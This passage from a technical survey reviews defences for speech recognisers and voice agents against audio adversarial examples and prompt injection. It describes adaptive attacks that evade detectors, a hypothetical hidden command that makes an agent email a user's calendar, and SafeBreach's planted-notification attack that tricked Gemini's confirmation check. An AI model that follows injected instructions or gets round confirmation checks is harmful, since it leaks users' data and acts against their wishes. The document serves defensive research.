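*Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes a defence that transcribes the first half of a recording and compares the result with the first half of the full transcript. It raises an alarm if the two differ too much. The first half of an unaltered recording of "then good bye said the rats and they went home" gave "then good bye said the raps", which nearly matches the start of the sentence. The first half of a recording altered to give "hey google please cancel my medical appointment" gave "he goes cancer". The attacker had optimised the perturbation for the whole recording.

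The check was tested on 100 recordings, half from Common Voice and half from LibriSpeech, altered with Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech. The results are given as the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen ordinary recording. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The check scored 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech, and it detected every CommanderSong recording tested. It doesn't change the transcript of ordinary speech, so its drawbacks are false alarms and the extra transcription.

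Yang and colleagues also tried to beat their own defence. Altering only the first half of the recording worked 2% of the time, and altering the halves separately and joining them failed. Optimising the whole recording and its first part together worked better, lowering the defence's AUC on one test to 0.61 when the attacker knew where the defence would cut the recording. Cutting at a random point raised the AUC to between 0.79 and 0.89. They concluded that the defence resisted adaptive attacks. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) still called it highly effective against traditional attacks.

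Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, were suspicious because the attacks in those tests had no limit on loudness and still often failed. They wrote a fresh version of the combined attack, which minimises

L(f(x′), t) + L(f(x′_first), t_first),

where x′ is the altered recording, t the target phrase, x′_first the opening part of the recording and t_first the opening part of the phrase. They took t_first from the phrase they wanted, since the recogniser's current transcript keeps changing during the search and would have set the two terms against each other. They required success with cuts at a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the recording at once, and this was enough to cover random cuts in between.

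The new attack fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time. The median perturbation peaked at 46 steps on the 16-bit scale, compared with 41 without the defence, so evading the detector made the perturbation only about 1 decibel louder.

This was the only speech defence among the 13 that Tramèr and colleagues defeated. Nearly all the developers of those defences had run their own adaptive tests, so a developer's report that a defence survived such a test is weaker evidence than it sounds. Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. The coding agents of 2025 and 2026 have begun to weaken that conclusion, at least for pictures and text.

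### Comparing transcripts before and after a distortion

Mild distortion leaves ordinary speech intelligible but may stop a faint perturbation from working, so engineers first tried distorting recordings to clean them. *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) lists several studies that proposed MP3 compression, for example, although Carlini and Wagner had already made perturbations that survived it. Yang and colleagues tried rounding, smoothing and a lower sampling rate, and found that attacks tailored to each defence succeeded 90% to 100% of the time.

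Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, used distortion to detect attacks instead. Their program transcribes the recording x, distorts it to get g(x), transcribes that too, and raises an alarm if

d(C(x), C(g(x))) > threshold,

where C is the recogniser and d is the share of characters that differ between the two transcripts. In one example, DeepSpeech heard "browse to evil dot com" in an altered recording. After rounding, it heard almost exactly what the speaker had said, "I'm sure I don't know what you're talking about".

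Three of their distortions were simple: a lower sampling rate, rounding to 6 bits, and turning down the highest and lowest frequencies. The other two rebuild the sound from a compact description of speech. One reduces the recording to its strength in 80 mel bands and then estimates a waveform with those strengths. The other, linear predictive coding, describes each sample as a weighted sum of the 20 before it plus a remainder:

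x(n) = a₁·x(n−1) + a₂·x(n−2) + … + a₂₀·x(n−20) + e(n).

The weights a, calculated anew for every 25 milliseconds of sound, describe the shape of the speaker's vocal tract. The program keeps the weights, replaces the remainder e(n) with random noise and recomputes the sound. The result sounds like a whisper but keeps most of what distinguishes one vowel or consonant from another.

Hussain and colleagues tested their defence on 100 Common Voice recordings. Against targeted attacks, including Qin and colleagues' attack designed for simulated rooms, it classified at least 95% of recordings correctly with every distortion. Against a universal perturbation that only garbles the transcript, accuracy was between 83% and 92%, because distorting the audio changes the transcript less when the attacker isn't forcing a completely different phrase.

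They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence. The new attack had to produce the target phrase both before and after the distortion. It used either the method of Athalye and colleagues or a differentiable copy of the distortion. Without a defence, the attack needed a perturbation of −45.3 dB on Carlini and Wagner's scale, where −31 dB is roughly the level of background noise in a quiet room, relative to speech. In the table, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing.

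| Distortion | Detector's accuracy, original attack | Loudness of adapted attack | Detector's accuracy, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower sampling rate | 100% | −32.7 dB | 50% |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 98.5% | −36.7 dB | 50% |
| Turning down high and low frequencies | 99.5% | −44.1 dB | 50% |
| Rebuilding from mel bands | 100% | −29.4 dB | 95.5% |
| | | −23.5 dB | 84% |
| | | −15.1 dB | 50% |
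| Linear predictive coding | 100% | −29.4 dB | 86% |
| | | −23.5 dB | 72.5% |
| | | −16.7 dB | 50% |

The simple distortions failed against perturbations that were still faint. The two that rebuild the speech did much better because the attacker had to change features that survive the reconstruction, which takes a louder sound. These two add 0.6 to 0.8 seconds of computing per recording, on a processor where DeepSpeech itself takes 2.5 seconds, and the second transcription can run alongside the first.

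Two things weaken the result. First, a better attack on the mel reconstruction might exist, as one did for rounding. Yang and colleagues beat rounding to multiples of 256 only with a perturbation of about −10 dB, which people would certainly hear. Hussain and colleagues used a better search and beat rounding four times as coarse, to multiples of 1,024, with a much quieter perturbation of −36.7 dB. Second, an attacker may be able to use a louder perturbation. At −23.5 dB, linear predictive coding already misclassified more than a quarter of recordings, and Carlini and Wagner's attacks on music were louder than that on average.

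### Removing what people cannot hear

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, set themselves a more modest aim. They accepted that adversarial examples would always exist and tried to make them audible. Their system compares the strength S of each frequency k at each moment n with the hearing threshold H from MP3-style compression, and deletes it if

S(n, k) ≤ H(n, k) + Φ.

With Φ = 0, the filter removes only sounds that people can't hear. With a higher Φ, it also removes some faint but audible sounds. A second filter removes all sound below 200 hertz or above 7,000 hertz. Kaldi was retrained on 81 hours of speech filtered this way.

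Accuracy on ordinary speech fell slightly. The word error rate on 333 test sentences was 5.9% for ordinary Kaldi, 6.1% with Φ = 0 and 7.8% with Φ = 14 decibels. Ordinary Kaldi's error rate rose to 8.7% on filtered speech, so it had been relying partly on sound that people can't hear, and an attacker can use the same sound.

The test used an attack that included both filters in its optimisation and had no limit on loudness. The target phrase for each of 50 short recordings was "send secret financial report". The signal-to-noise ratios are averages over short segments of the successful sounds, and a negative ratio means the perturbation was stronger than the speech.

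| System | Successful attacks out of 50 | Average signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, perturbation hidden by masking | 37 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 | none succeeded |

According to the paper's introduction, Dompteur forces an attacker to add 24.33 decibels of noise on average. That figure is the difference between 8.7 and −15.6, so it comes from the setting where only two attacks worked. With Φ = 0, every attack worked and the noise rose by about 5 decibels. The defence has an effect, but it depends on removing some sound that people can hear.

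The zero in the last row also calls for caution, because it is the warning sign that Athalye and colleagues described. Eisenhofer and colleagues point out that an attacker with no limit could replace the recording with the spoken command, so the search must have missed solutions. One likely reason is that it set the gradient to zero for every sound the filter removed. A zero gradient gives no indication that making one of those sounds louder would carry it past the filter, just as it gives an attack on rounded samples no indication that a sample is close to the next step. A search that ignored the filter when computing the gradient might find more solutions.

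Music was harder to defend than speech. With Φ = 6, 45 of 50 attacks hidden in music succeeded, at an average signal-to-noise ratio of 16 decibels. Eisenhofer and colleagues say that this ratio understates the distortion in music because music varies more in loudness, and that these examples sounded about as distorted as the others.

Participants in a 355-person listening test could easily tell sounds made to attack Dompteur from clean recordings. That meets the defence's aim, but people who notice a noise may not recognise it as an attack. In Yuan and colleagues' study, most listeners who heard noise in the songs blamed the speaker or the radio. Dompteur is also little help against perturbations that are audible but sound natural, such as AudioHijack's artificial echoes.

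### Rebuilding the recording with a generative model

Purification goes further than filtering by using a generative model, trained only on ordinary speech, to produce a new version of the recording. The model is meant to reproduce the words but leave out the perturbation, which is unlike anything in its training data.

Yang and colleagues tested an autoencoder as a defence. An autoencoder is a pair of networks in which one compresses each frame of sound into a short list of numbers and the other rebuilds the frame from that list. It badly damaged ordinary speech, raising DeepSpeech's word error rate on clean recordings from 27.5% to 57.6% on Common Voice and from 12.4% to 30.0% on LibriSpeech. It also failed to recover the attacked recordings, whose transcripts still had error rates of 76.5% and 99.4% when compared with what the speaker had said.

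The autoencoder seemed to do better on a simpler system that recognises ten one-word commands, where it cut the attack's success from 84% to 8.2%. But random guessing among ten words would also produce the attacker's word about 10% of the time, so the autoencoder may just have destroyed the sound. Plain rounding cut the attack's success to 2.1%, restored the correct word in 63.8% of cases and barely affected accuracy on commands that had not been attacked. Yang and colleagues saw no reason to run an adaptive attack on the autoencoder after that.

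Better generators would damage the recording less. A diffusion model, for example, can add enough noise to it to drown out the perturbation, then remove the noise in many small steps. An attacker could respond by optimising through the generator or approximating it. Two of the image defences that Athalye and colleagues attacked used generative models to remove perturbations. Accuracy fell to 9% with one and to 55%, on handwritten digits, with the other, which was the only one of the seven that they did not fully break. They showed that the principle behind even this defence offered no protection, and that their attack fell short only because the generator was imperfect.

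### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the right answer each time. The training looks for parameters θ that minimise

average over (x, y) of [ the largest value of ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) for any δ with no element above ε ],

where x is an input, y its correct label and ℓ the loss. The inner part is the attacker's problem and the outer part the developer's.

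This approach held up best in the 2018 study. The version in one of the nine papers kept 47% accuracy on small colour pictures under attack, while most of the other defences fell to between 0% and 9% at the same limit on the perturbation. Athalye and colleagues found no sign that it worked by hiding the gradient. Still, 47% is only about half the 95% that an undefended network scored on unaltered pictures. A related method, which trained partly on attacks prepared in advance against another model, kept only 15%, even with a tighter limit.

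Researchers have proposed adversarial training for speech recognisers too, but the computing required is a greater obstacle there. If the program takes ten gradient steps to attack each recording before learning from it, training takes about 11 times as much computing. That would be hard to manage for a model trained on as much speech as Whisper, and ten steps is very few compared with the thousands used in targeted attacks on speech. Using a weak attack in training is risky because Tramèr and colleagues found that the resulting models don't resist stronger ones. Adversarial training also usually reduces accuracy on ordinary speech.

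This training protects only against the kinds of attack it includes, so the limit ε must also cover the changes an attacker will make. A cap on the change to each audio sample covers faint hiss, but not artificial echoes, altered rhythm or second-long prefixes as loud as the speech, all of which have worked against speech systems.

### Countermeasures for audio-language models

Transcript checks are harder to use with chat models because a model can give many good answers to the same recording, so different wording doesn't imply an attack. Chen and colleagues, who developed AudioHijack, therefore adapted several defences, mostly from work on written prompt injection.

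The simplest defence was a warning in the prompt. It explained auditory prompt injection, gave one example each of a normal and a hijacked exchange, and told the model to ignore injected instructions. For four of the six kinds of misbehaviour, the attack's success rate on Voxtral-Mini fell by less than seven percentage points. The drop was larger for refusals and phishing links. The warning mostly failed even though the test favoured it, since Chen and colleagues had made the recordings for the undefended model.

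They also gave the model the user's instruction and its own reply, and prompted it to classify whether the reply followed an injected command. This check caught 28% of attacks and raised false alarms on 4% of ordinary recordings. It worked best when the reply was openly malicious. It almost never caught attacks that produced refusals or claims to hear nothing, because such replies could also be honest answers to the request.

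A third defence came from UniGuardian, a 2025 method for text. It hides some of the audio tokens and measures how much the model's predictions change:

D = KL(p ‖ p_masked) + KL(p_masked ‖ p),

where p and p_masked are the model's probabilities for the next token before and after hiding, and KL is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. An adversarial recording should react differently from an ordinary one because its effect depends on many small changes working together. The AUC was between 0.71 and 0.85, with the best results when few tokens were hidden. If the threshold is set so that the detector misses attacks as often as it raises false alarms, both rates are between 21% and 36%.

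WaveGuard did worst, with an AUC below 0.6 for all four distortions that Chen and colleagues tried. They suggest that the distortions don't remove a perturbation shaped like an echo. But the test wasn't entirely fair to WaveGuard, because Chen and colleagues had to replace its transcript comparison with a difference in probabilities. The distortions they list also don't include rebuilding the sound from mel bands, which was the strongest in the original tests.

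The best detector looked inside the model. AudioHijack works partly by drawing attention to the recording and away from the user's request, so Chen and colleagues computed

D_attn = W_recording − W_request

for every layer and attention head, where W is the attention that the reply pays to each part of the input. They reduced this long list of differences to a few numbers and trained a simple classifier on them. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

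They then weakened the part of the attack that raises attention, as an attacker who knew about the detector might. The share of attacks caught fell from 93% to 69%, and the share of alarms that were correct fell from 98% to 90%. The attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between a strong attack and a hidden one, which is fair for the one setting they changed. But they didn't put the detector itself into the attack's loss, as Tramèr and colleagues did with the check on partial transcripts. An attack that tried to keep D_attn within its normal range might evade the detector much more often. The 69% is therefore better read as the most the detector can be relied on to catch than as a worst case. Running the detector requires access to the model's attention, so a company that rents a model through a programming interface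 would depend on the provider.

Defences against written prompt injection have a similar record, and *The Attacker Moves Second* broke all 12 it tested. For sound, the AudioHijack tests are early ones, run by the people who designed the attack. They had good reason to look for its weaknesses, but they tried each defence only briefly.

### Why rare attacks make detection harder

A false-alarm rate of 4% may look low. Suppose that one recording in 10,000 is an attack and a company runs the self-check on all of them. It has a 28% chance of catching the one attack, so on average it raises 0.28 true alarms. It also raises false alarms on 4% of the other 9,999 recordings, which is about 400. The share of alarms that are true is

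0.28 / (0.28 + 400) ≈ 1 in 1,430.

A user who gives an assistant 25 recordings a day would get about one false alarm daily, and anyone who had to investigate these alarms would soon stop.

Attention monitoring looks far better in the published figures, with 98% of its alarms correct, but that percentage depends on how many of the test recordings were attacks. If half were, the detector must have raised false alarms on about 1.9% of the ordinary recordings. At that rate, if only one recording in 10,000 were an attack, about one alarm in 200 would be correct. Under the same assumptions, the figures for the adapted attack give about one correct alarm in 1,100.

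For half of all alarms to be true, the self-check would need to raise a false alarm on no more than about one ordinary recording in 36,000. A small test cannot establish a rate that low. If a detector raises no false alarms on 100 ordinary recordings, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Hussain and colleagues report that WaveGuard caught nearly all of the older targeted attacks with no false alarms, but they used only 100 ordinary recordings, so the result is weak evidence of how it would behave on millions.

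The real share of recordings that are attacks is unknown, and it could be far higher for a particular target than for the public. A false alarm is also much more disruptive if the system blocks the recording than if it asks the user to confirm a sensitive action.

### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

All of these defences leave open the possibility of a better attack. Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee, although only for small perturbations. Take a system that recognises single commands such as "stop" and "go". It makes many copies of a recording, adds fresh random noise to each, recognises every copy separately and gives the answer that gets the most votes. If the noise in each sample has standard deviation σ, and the winning command has probability p on a noisy copy, then no perturbation smaller than

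R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. The size of a perturbation here is the square root of the sum of its squared changes to the samples. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve that leaves a share p of the curve below it. (This Φ has nothing to do with Dompteur's.) It is 0 when p is one half, 1.28 at 0.9 and 2.33 at 0.99.

The guarantee holds because a perturbation only shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that most of the votes stay the same. In the worst case, a shift of size d lowers the winner's probability from p to

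Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

and this stays above one half as long as d is smaller than R. The argument makes no assumption about the recogniser or the attacker's method, so no adaptive attack can break it.

With σ = 0.01, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1, and p = 0.99, R is about 0.023. One second of sound has 16,000 samples, so the guarantee covers an average change of 0.023 / √16,000 ≈ 0.00018 per sample (root mean square), or about 6 steps on the 16-bit scale. By comparison, in speech with an average level of 0.1, AudioHijack's perturbation would average about 113 steps at the signal-to-noise ratio Chen and colleagues report. In a longer recording, R stays the same but is spread over more samples, so the average allowed change is half as large for four seconds of sound.

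Developers can raise σ to get a larger radius, but the recogniser then makes more mistakes on the noisy copies, so p and ordinary accuracy both fall. They also have to estimate p, and even if every copy gives the same answer, they need about 690 copies to be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99. At DeepSpeech's speed in the WaveGuard tests, processing that many copies of one short recording would take 29 minutes, although graphics cards could process many at once.

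The distance R also reflects hearing poorly, because it measures only the energy of a change. If the whole guaranteed radius of 0.023 went into one sample, it would move that sample by about 760 steps, which could be an audible click in a quiet passage, while the same energy spread under a loud sound would go unnoticed. Turning the volume down by 1% is inaudible, but for one second of speech at a level of 0.1 it is a change of about 0.13, more than five times the radius. A slight delay or a little echo can also produce a very large distance even though the recording sounds much the same. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover many changes that people wouldn't notice, including the kind AudioHijack uses.

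Voting is harder for sentences because they have so many possible transcripts. If each word of a ten-word sentence has an independent 95% chance of surviving the noise, the whole sentence survives only 60% of the time, and R shrinks to 0.0025. When p is below one half, this formula gives no guarantee.

One solution is to line up the transcripts and vote on each word. Suppose three noisy copies give "unlock the front floor", "unlock a front door" and "unload the front door". Every transcript is wrong, but the majority at each position gives "unlock the front door". Voting improves accuracy, but the formula no longer applies directly, because it covers a question that the system can answer from one noisy copy at a time. A word's position in the vote depends on how all the transcripts line up, and an inserted or missing word can shift everything after it.

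A developer could keep the guarantee by asking a narrower question, such as whether the transcript contains the word "unlock". If the word is missing from the transcripts of 99% of noisy copies, no perturbation smaller than 0.023 can make it appear in the majority, however the rest of the sentence changes. The same vote could decide whether an audio-language model calls its email tool, since the answer is yes or no even if the wording of every reply differs. Each request would need hundreds of runs of a large model, so the method would make sense only for the few actions where a mistake is serious.

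## Limiting what a voice command can do

An attacker who fools a speech model gains little if the model can't do anything important by itself. If a lock also requires a spoken code, a hidden "unlock the front door" command won't open it unless the attacker knows the code. This defence doesn't depend on detecting the perturbation, so it can work even against a sound that every detector misses.

### The argument for security outside the model

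In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue that most companies shouldn't pay for a robust model, meaning one that resists adversarial examples. Robust models can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train, and they usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. A company can often reduce the risk more cheaply by changing the system around the model.

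Their argument compares the cost of errors. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong no more often than other inputs. If all errors cost the same, and training costs nothing extra, the two models break even when

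z = A · p.

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model is worth having only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that errors rarely cost the same. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake, their comparison gives

z = A·k·p / (1 − p + k·p).

Suppose that one voice command in 10,000 is an attack, and that opening the door to a burglar is 1,000 times as bad as playing the wrong song. The robust model is worth using even if it loses 8.6 percentage points of accuracy. If requiring a code for the lock reduces the expected harm of an attack to ten times that of an ordinary mistake, the acceptable loss falls to about 0.1 points, which removes most of the reason for using a robust model.

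Raff and colleagues then examined eight published cases and thought robust models should be part of the remedy in two of them. In one, researchers got malicious files past the antivirus program Cylance by adding text from its list of trusted software. Anyone could obtain the program and take it apart, so there were few other remedies. The other case involved a facial-recognition company that had left its code and training data exposed online.

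Raff and colleagues proposed other measures for some of the remaining cases and none for the rest. Thieves in China had used stolen photos and deepfakes to pass a tax system's facial check and obtain $77 million. For this case, they suggested fingerprints or a cryptographic key issued in person. For an attack on speaker verification in which an impostor plays a universal perturbation while speaking, they suggested accepting voice logins only from registered devices, such as a phone with a particular number.

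The researchers suggested these remedies after the event and did not test them. They also consider full-access attacks impractical, because someone who knows everything about a system probably has an easier way in. That assumption is doubtful for voice agents built on Whisper or Voxtral, because the developers publish the parameters and an attacker can study the model on their own computer, as with Cylance.

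Measures outside the model also have drawbacks, as Raff and colleagues concede. People use voice agents to get things done while driving or cooking, and an agent that asks about every step loses much of that advantage. When Google made a second login step compulsory for Nest accounts, Trusted Reviews' *Google now requires two factor authentication for Nest devices* quoted a thermostat owner who objected to the "added hassle" of turning on the air conditioning. That complaint was about logging in, but restrictions on voice commands raise the same problem. They inconvenience every user every day, although few will ever face an attack.

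### A hidden instruction in a meeting recording

Suppose a user gives a voice agent a recording of a meeting and asks for a summary. One participant has altered the recording with a method like AudioHijack to make the agent list the user's calendar and email it to an outside address.

Without restrictions, the model calls the calendar tool, receives the entries and passes them to the email tool. The user might notice only that the summary is missing or odd. By then the email has been sent, and deleting the recording won't undo that.

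### Confirmation on a second channel

The agent could stop before sending and ask for approval on a channel that the recording can't control, such as the phone's screen. Ordinary software, not the model, should write the question from the actual tool call, for example "Send 14 calendar entries to this address?" A user who asked only for a summary has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong.

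Some models ask for approval without being forced to, as Voxtral-Mini often did in the AudioHijack tests. But a hijacked model may not ask, or may describe the action falsely. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend that designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

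Asking the user to confirm an action can stop an unwanted one whether the instruction came from an altered recording, an ultrasonic signal or a cloned voice. It can't stop a false summary, because there is no action to approve. It also depends on the user reading the question. If an agent asks 20 times a day and one request in 10,000 is an attack, the user will see an attack about once every 500 days, after approving thousands of harmless requests. Asking only about payments, emails to new addresses and similar actions would make the user more likely to read each question.

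### How attackers obtained a spoken "yes" from Gemini users

Confirmation is much weaker when the attack comes through the same channel as the question and the answer. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026) describes a demonstration attack on the voice assistant in Google's Gemini that used only plain text. The attacker sends a message through WhatsApp, Slack or another app that produces phone notifications. When the user asks Gemini to read out the notifications, the model also takes in instructions hidden in the message. The attacker doesn't need to alter any sound or have access to the model's parameters.

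Google had already blocked an earlier version of the attack, in which planted text told Gemini to open the user's windows the next time the user said "yes" or "thanks". Gemini refused every time the SafeBreach researcher tried it. From further trials, the researcher inferred that Google's check compared the user's answer with Gemini's previous output to see whether a "yes" made sense as permission.

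The new attack made Gemini ask for permission in a form the user was unlikely to take in, together with a harmless question. When the user said yes to the harmless question, Google's check treated this as approval of the hidden request. In demonstrations, the attack opened windows, made a phone join a Zoom call with its camera on, and scheduled a task that would read the user's recent messages every evening. It also saved a false name in Gemini's long-term memory, which is tied to the user's account and so can affect other devices. SafeBreach gives no success rates for the new attack.

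A separate screen prompt naming the window or the Zoom call would have made the deception much harder. But people tend to have notifications read aloud when they aren't holding the phone, for example while driving. The safest confirmation is therefore most inconvenient when a voice assistant is most useful. One compromise is to hold such requests until the driver stops.

Some of the harm involved no further tool call. The attacker could make Gemini announce a fake message in which one of the user's real contacts asked for documents. The user, not Gemini, would then send the documents, so limiting Gemini's actions wouldn't help.

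SafeBreach reported the problem in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated it. TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that researchers found no evidence of real attacks. The classifier stops the reported attacks by recognising suspicious content, so it may miss a new approach, as the previous check did.

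### Narrow permissions for each tool

An agent doesn't need email to summarise meetings. If it has no email tool during that task, a hidden instruction to send the calendar fails even if it completely controls the model's output. The failed call can also serve as a warning, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works.

The agencies' guidance gives two examples of excessive access: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The agencies also recommend credentials that the system issues only when a task needs them. A request to "summarise this" would then not unlock the email tool, but "summarise this and email it to the team" would, and the hidden instruction could use the tool too. To prevent that, the credential has to limit the recipients as well as the tool.

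Even a limit on recipients can fail to stop a leak. If the agent may write only to people who attended the meeting, it can still send the calendar to the attacker, who was there. In general, limiting permissions reduces the damage from any attack but doesn't stop misuse of what the agent is allowed to do.

Limits on voice commands also have to cover the final result of a command. Gemini checked whether a web address was safe before opening it, but SafeBreach used an approved address that redirected the phone to Zoom.

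Limits make the agent less flexible for the user. Somebody has to set them, and the agent will refuse some reasonable requests, such as sending the notes to a new client. Organisations probably grant broad access so often because it avoids these refusals.

### A second factor for payments and locks

For a few serious actions, the system can require something that a voice command doesn't supply, such as a code or a fingerprint. Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for companies that connect smart-home devices to its assistant, offers a yes-or-no question or a PIN. Google doesn't recommend the yes-or-no question for security devices and describes the PIN as ideal for them. It allows the yes-or-no question for arming an alarm but requires a PIN to disarm it.

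The rules for locks are less clear. In *Smart Home- Lock/Unlock smart lock* (Tahaiqbal), a thread on Google's Nest forum, a developer asks whether the PIN is optional. A volunteer expert replies that secondary verification is compulsory for locks, but the documentation quoted in the question only recommends a PIN. Homey's *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant* explains how owners of its smart-home system can switch on a four-digit PIN and choose which locks, alarms and garage doors it protects, so owners have to turn it on themselves.

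Requiring a PIN would stop an "open my door" command hidden in a song, unless the attacker knew the PIN. On a speaker without a screen, the user says the PIN aloud, so a visitor could overhear it or a device could record it. Entering the PIN on a phone avoids this but requires having the phone. A fingerprint check would also have blocked the $5,000 transfer in Krčo and colleagues' simulated bank, if the screen had shown the payee and the amount.

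Google suggests reducing the nuisance by asking for verification only when the owner's electronic key is not near the door. This protects an empty house without bothering an owner who has just arrived. But if the owner is at home and left the key by the door, a hidden command in a video could open the door without verification.

In the meeting example, requiring a second factor for payments and locks would not prevent the attack, because the attacker wants an email. Extending the requirement to every email would stop the theft, but few people would accept a fingerprint check each time they dictated a reply.

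### Speaker and liveness checks

Speaker verification can restrict private actions to the owner's voice. This blocks commands from a visitor or the television, although cloned voices and optimised sounds can fool it. A liveness check tries to confirm that a person is speaking live, often by looking for traces of a loudspeaker or asking for a random phrase. It makes old recordings much less useful. But an attacker may be able to generate the random phrase in a cloned voice on demand, and the Chinese tax thieves used deepfakes to imitate a live person's responses to a camera.

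Neither check helps with the meeting recording. The user asked for a summary, so the request passes. The recording is supposed to contain other people's voices, so applying the checks to it would reject the meeting itself. The checks also fail against Krčo and colleagues' backdoor, because the real owner is speaking.

Detectors also refuse some genuine users. One that rejects as much live speech as Void did might be tolerable for banking, but not for turning on a light.

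### Limits on queries

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) studies deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users, to which the researchers had full access. It finds that attackers seldom succeed on the first attempt, even when they know every component and the model's parameters. It therefore suggests that a system stop processing inputs and returning results after several wrong ones.

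A daily query limit works best against attacks that use the target's answers to refine the input. Occam needs up to 30,000 queries, which would take up to 300 days at 100 queries a day. An attacker with 100 accounts could finish in three days, so Raff and colleagues' suggestion of requiring a credit card for each account matters as much as the limit. They also suggest retraining the model regularly. If a company retrained it every quarter, an attacker with one account would face several models before finishing, though a perturbation made for one model may still work on the next.

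Limiting the number of guesses also protects short codes. An attacker with five guesses at a random four-digit PIN has a 1 in 2,000 chance of opening the lock, but with unlimited guesses would eventually open it.

A query limit would not stop the meeting attack, because the attacker prepares the recording on a private copy of the model and the user submits it only once. Limiting the number of emails the agent may send would not help either, since one message can hold the whole calendar. That limit would help if an attacker were using the agent to send spam to thousands of people.

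Most users would never notice a sensible limit on the number of wrong codes. It would be more annoying for people whose speech the system often misunderstands, and a prankster could lock an owner out by giving wrong codes.

### Keeping outside content from choosing actions

The most thorough measure is to prevent the recording from influencing which tools the agent uses. David C gives the rationale in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately, but a language model has no boundary between the two. David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider may always be able to trick it into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

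He therefore favours safeguards that don't rely on a language model. He cites a rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes somebody's content, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails a company can't read its calendars, so a model reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

In the meeting example, the agent would set its plan from the user's request alone: process the recording, write a summary, and show it to the user. The model that processes the recording would have no tools. The hidden instruction could make that model write "email the calendar", but the words would only appear as strange text in the summary. This would block the theft without needing to detect the hidden instruction, but the attacker could still insert a false decision or a phishing link into the summary.

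The restriction interferes with tasks in which the content is supposed to determine the action. For "Email everyone the tasks they agreed to", the text and perhaps the recipients must come from the recording. The developer can allow messages only to addresses from the original invitation, or have the user check each message. "Do whatever Anna asked me to do" lets the recording's content determine the actions by design, so the agent would have to refuse or ask about every step.

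The system also has to distinguish outside audio from the user's speech. An uploaded file is easy to label, but in Liu and colleagues' 2026 tests with live speech, the attacker's command reached the same microphone as the user's. Treating everything from that microphone as outside content would make the agent useless, but the attack would still work if the system treated it all as the user's request. Agents that take live speech therefore still need confirmation and narrow permissions.

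### What the official guidance asks for

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend several overlapping measures, including human approval for high-impact actions, minimum permissions, monitoring and limits on resource use. They also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether something simpler would work. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice on permissions and human approval in July. David C adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model.

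This advice is not legally binding, and it covers agents in general. The joint guidance gives no figures for how much each measure reduces successful attacks or how much of users' time it takes, so it is hard to say how many confirmations are worth having. Removing the email tool from a program that only summarises meetings is an easier decision, because the task doesn't require it.

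## Incident records and surveys of practitioners

How many confirmations a voice agent should ask for depends on how often people attack it. Nobody knows how common attacks through voice commands are, and incident databases and surveys of people who build AI systems give only indirect evidence.

### What the databases count

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. Journalists, users and researchers submit the cases, and reviewers check each one by hand, according to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), which drew on 1,130 incidents up to the end of 2024. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives a total of 1,366 incidents as of March 2026, based on 5,499 reports.

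Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, found no incidents in this database that came from adversarial examples or from any attack that computes gradients. Their 2022 search covered sound, pictures and text, but most of the voice agents that AudioHijack targets did not exist yet.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) lists 101 techniques in its May 2026 edition. The catalogue also includes case studies, some of which describe crimes and others tests. Raff and colleagues took most of their eight cases from ATLAS and had to mark those in which academics had attacked a system without malice.

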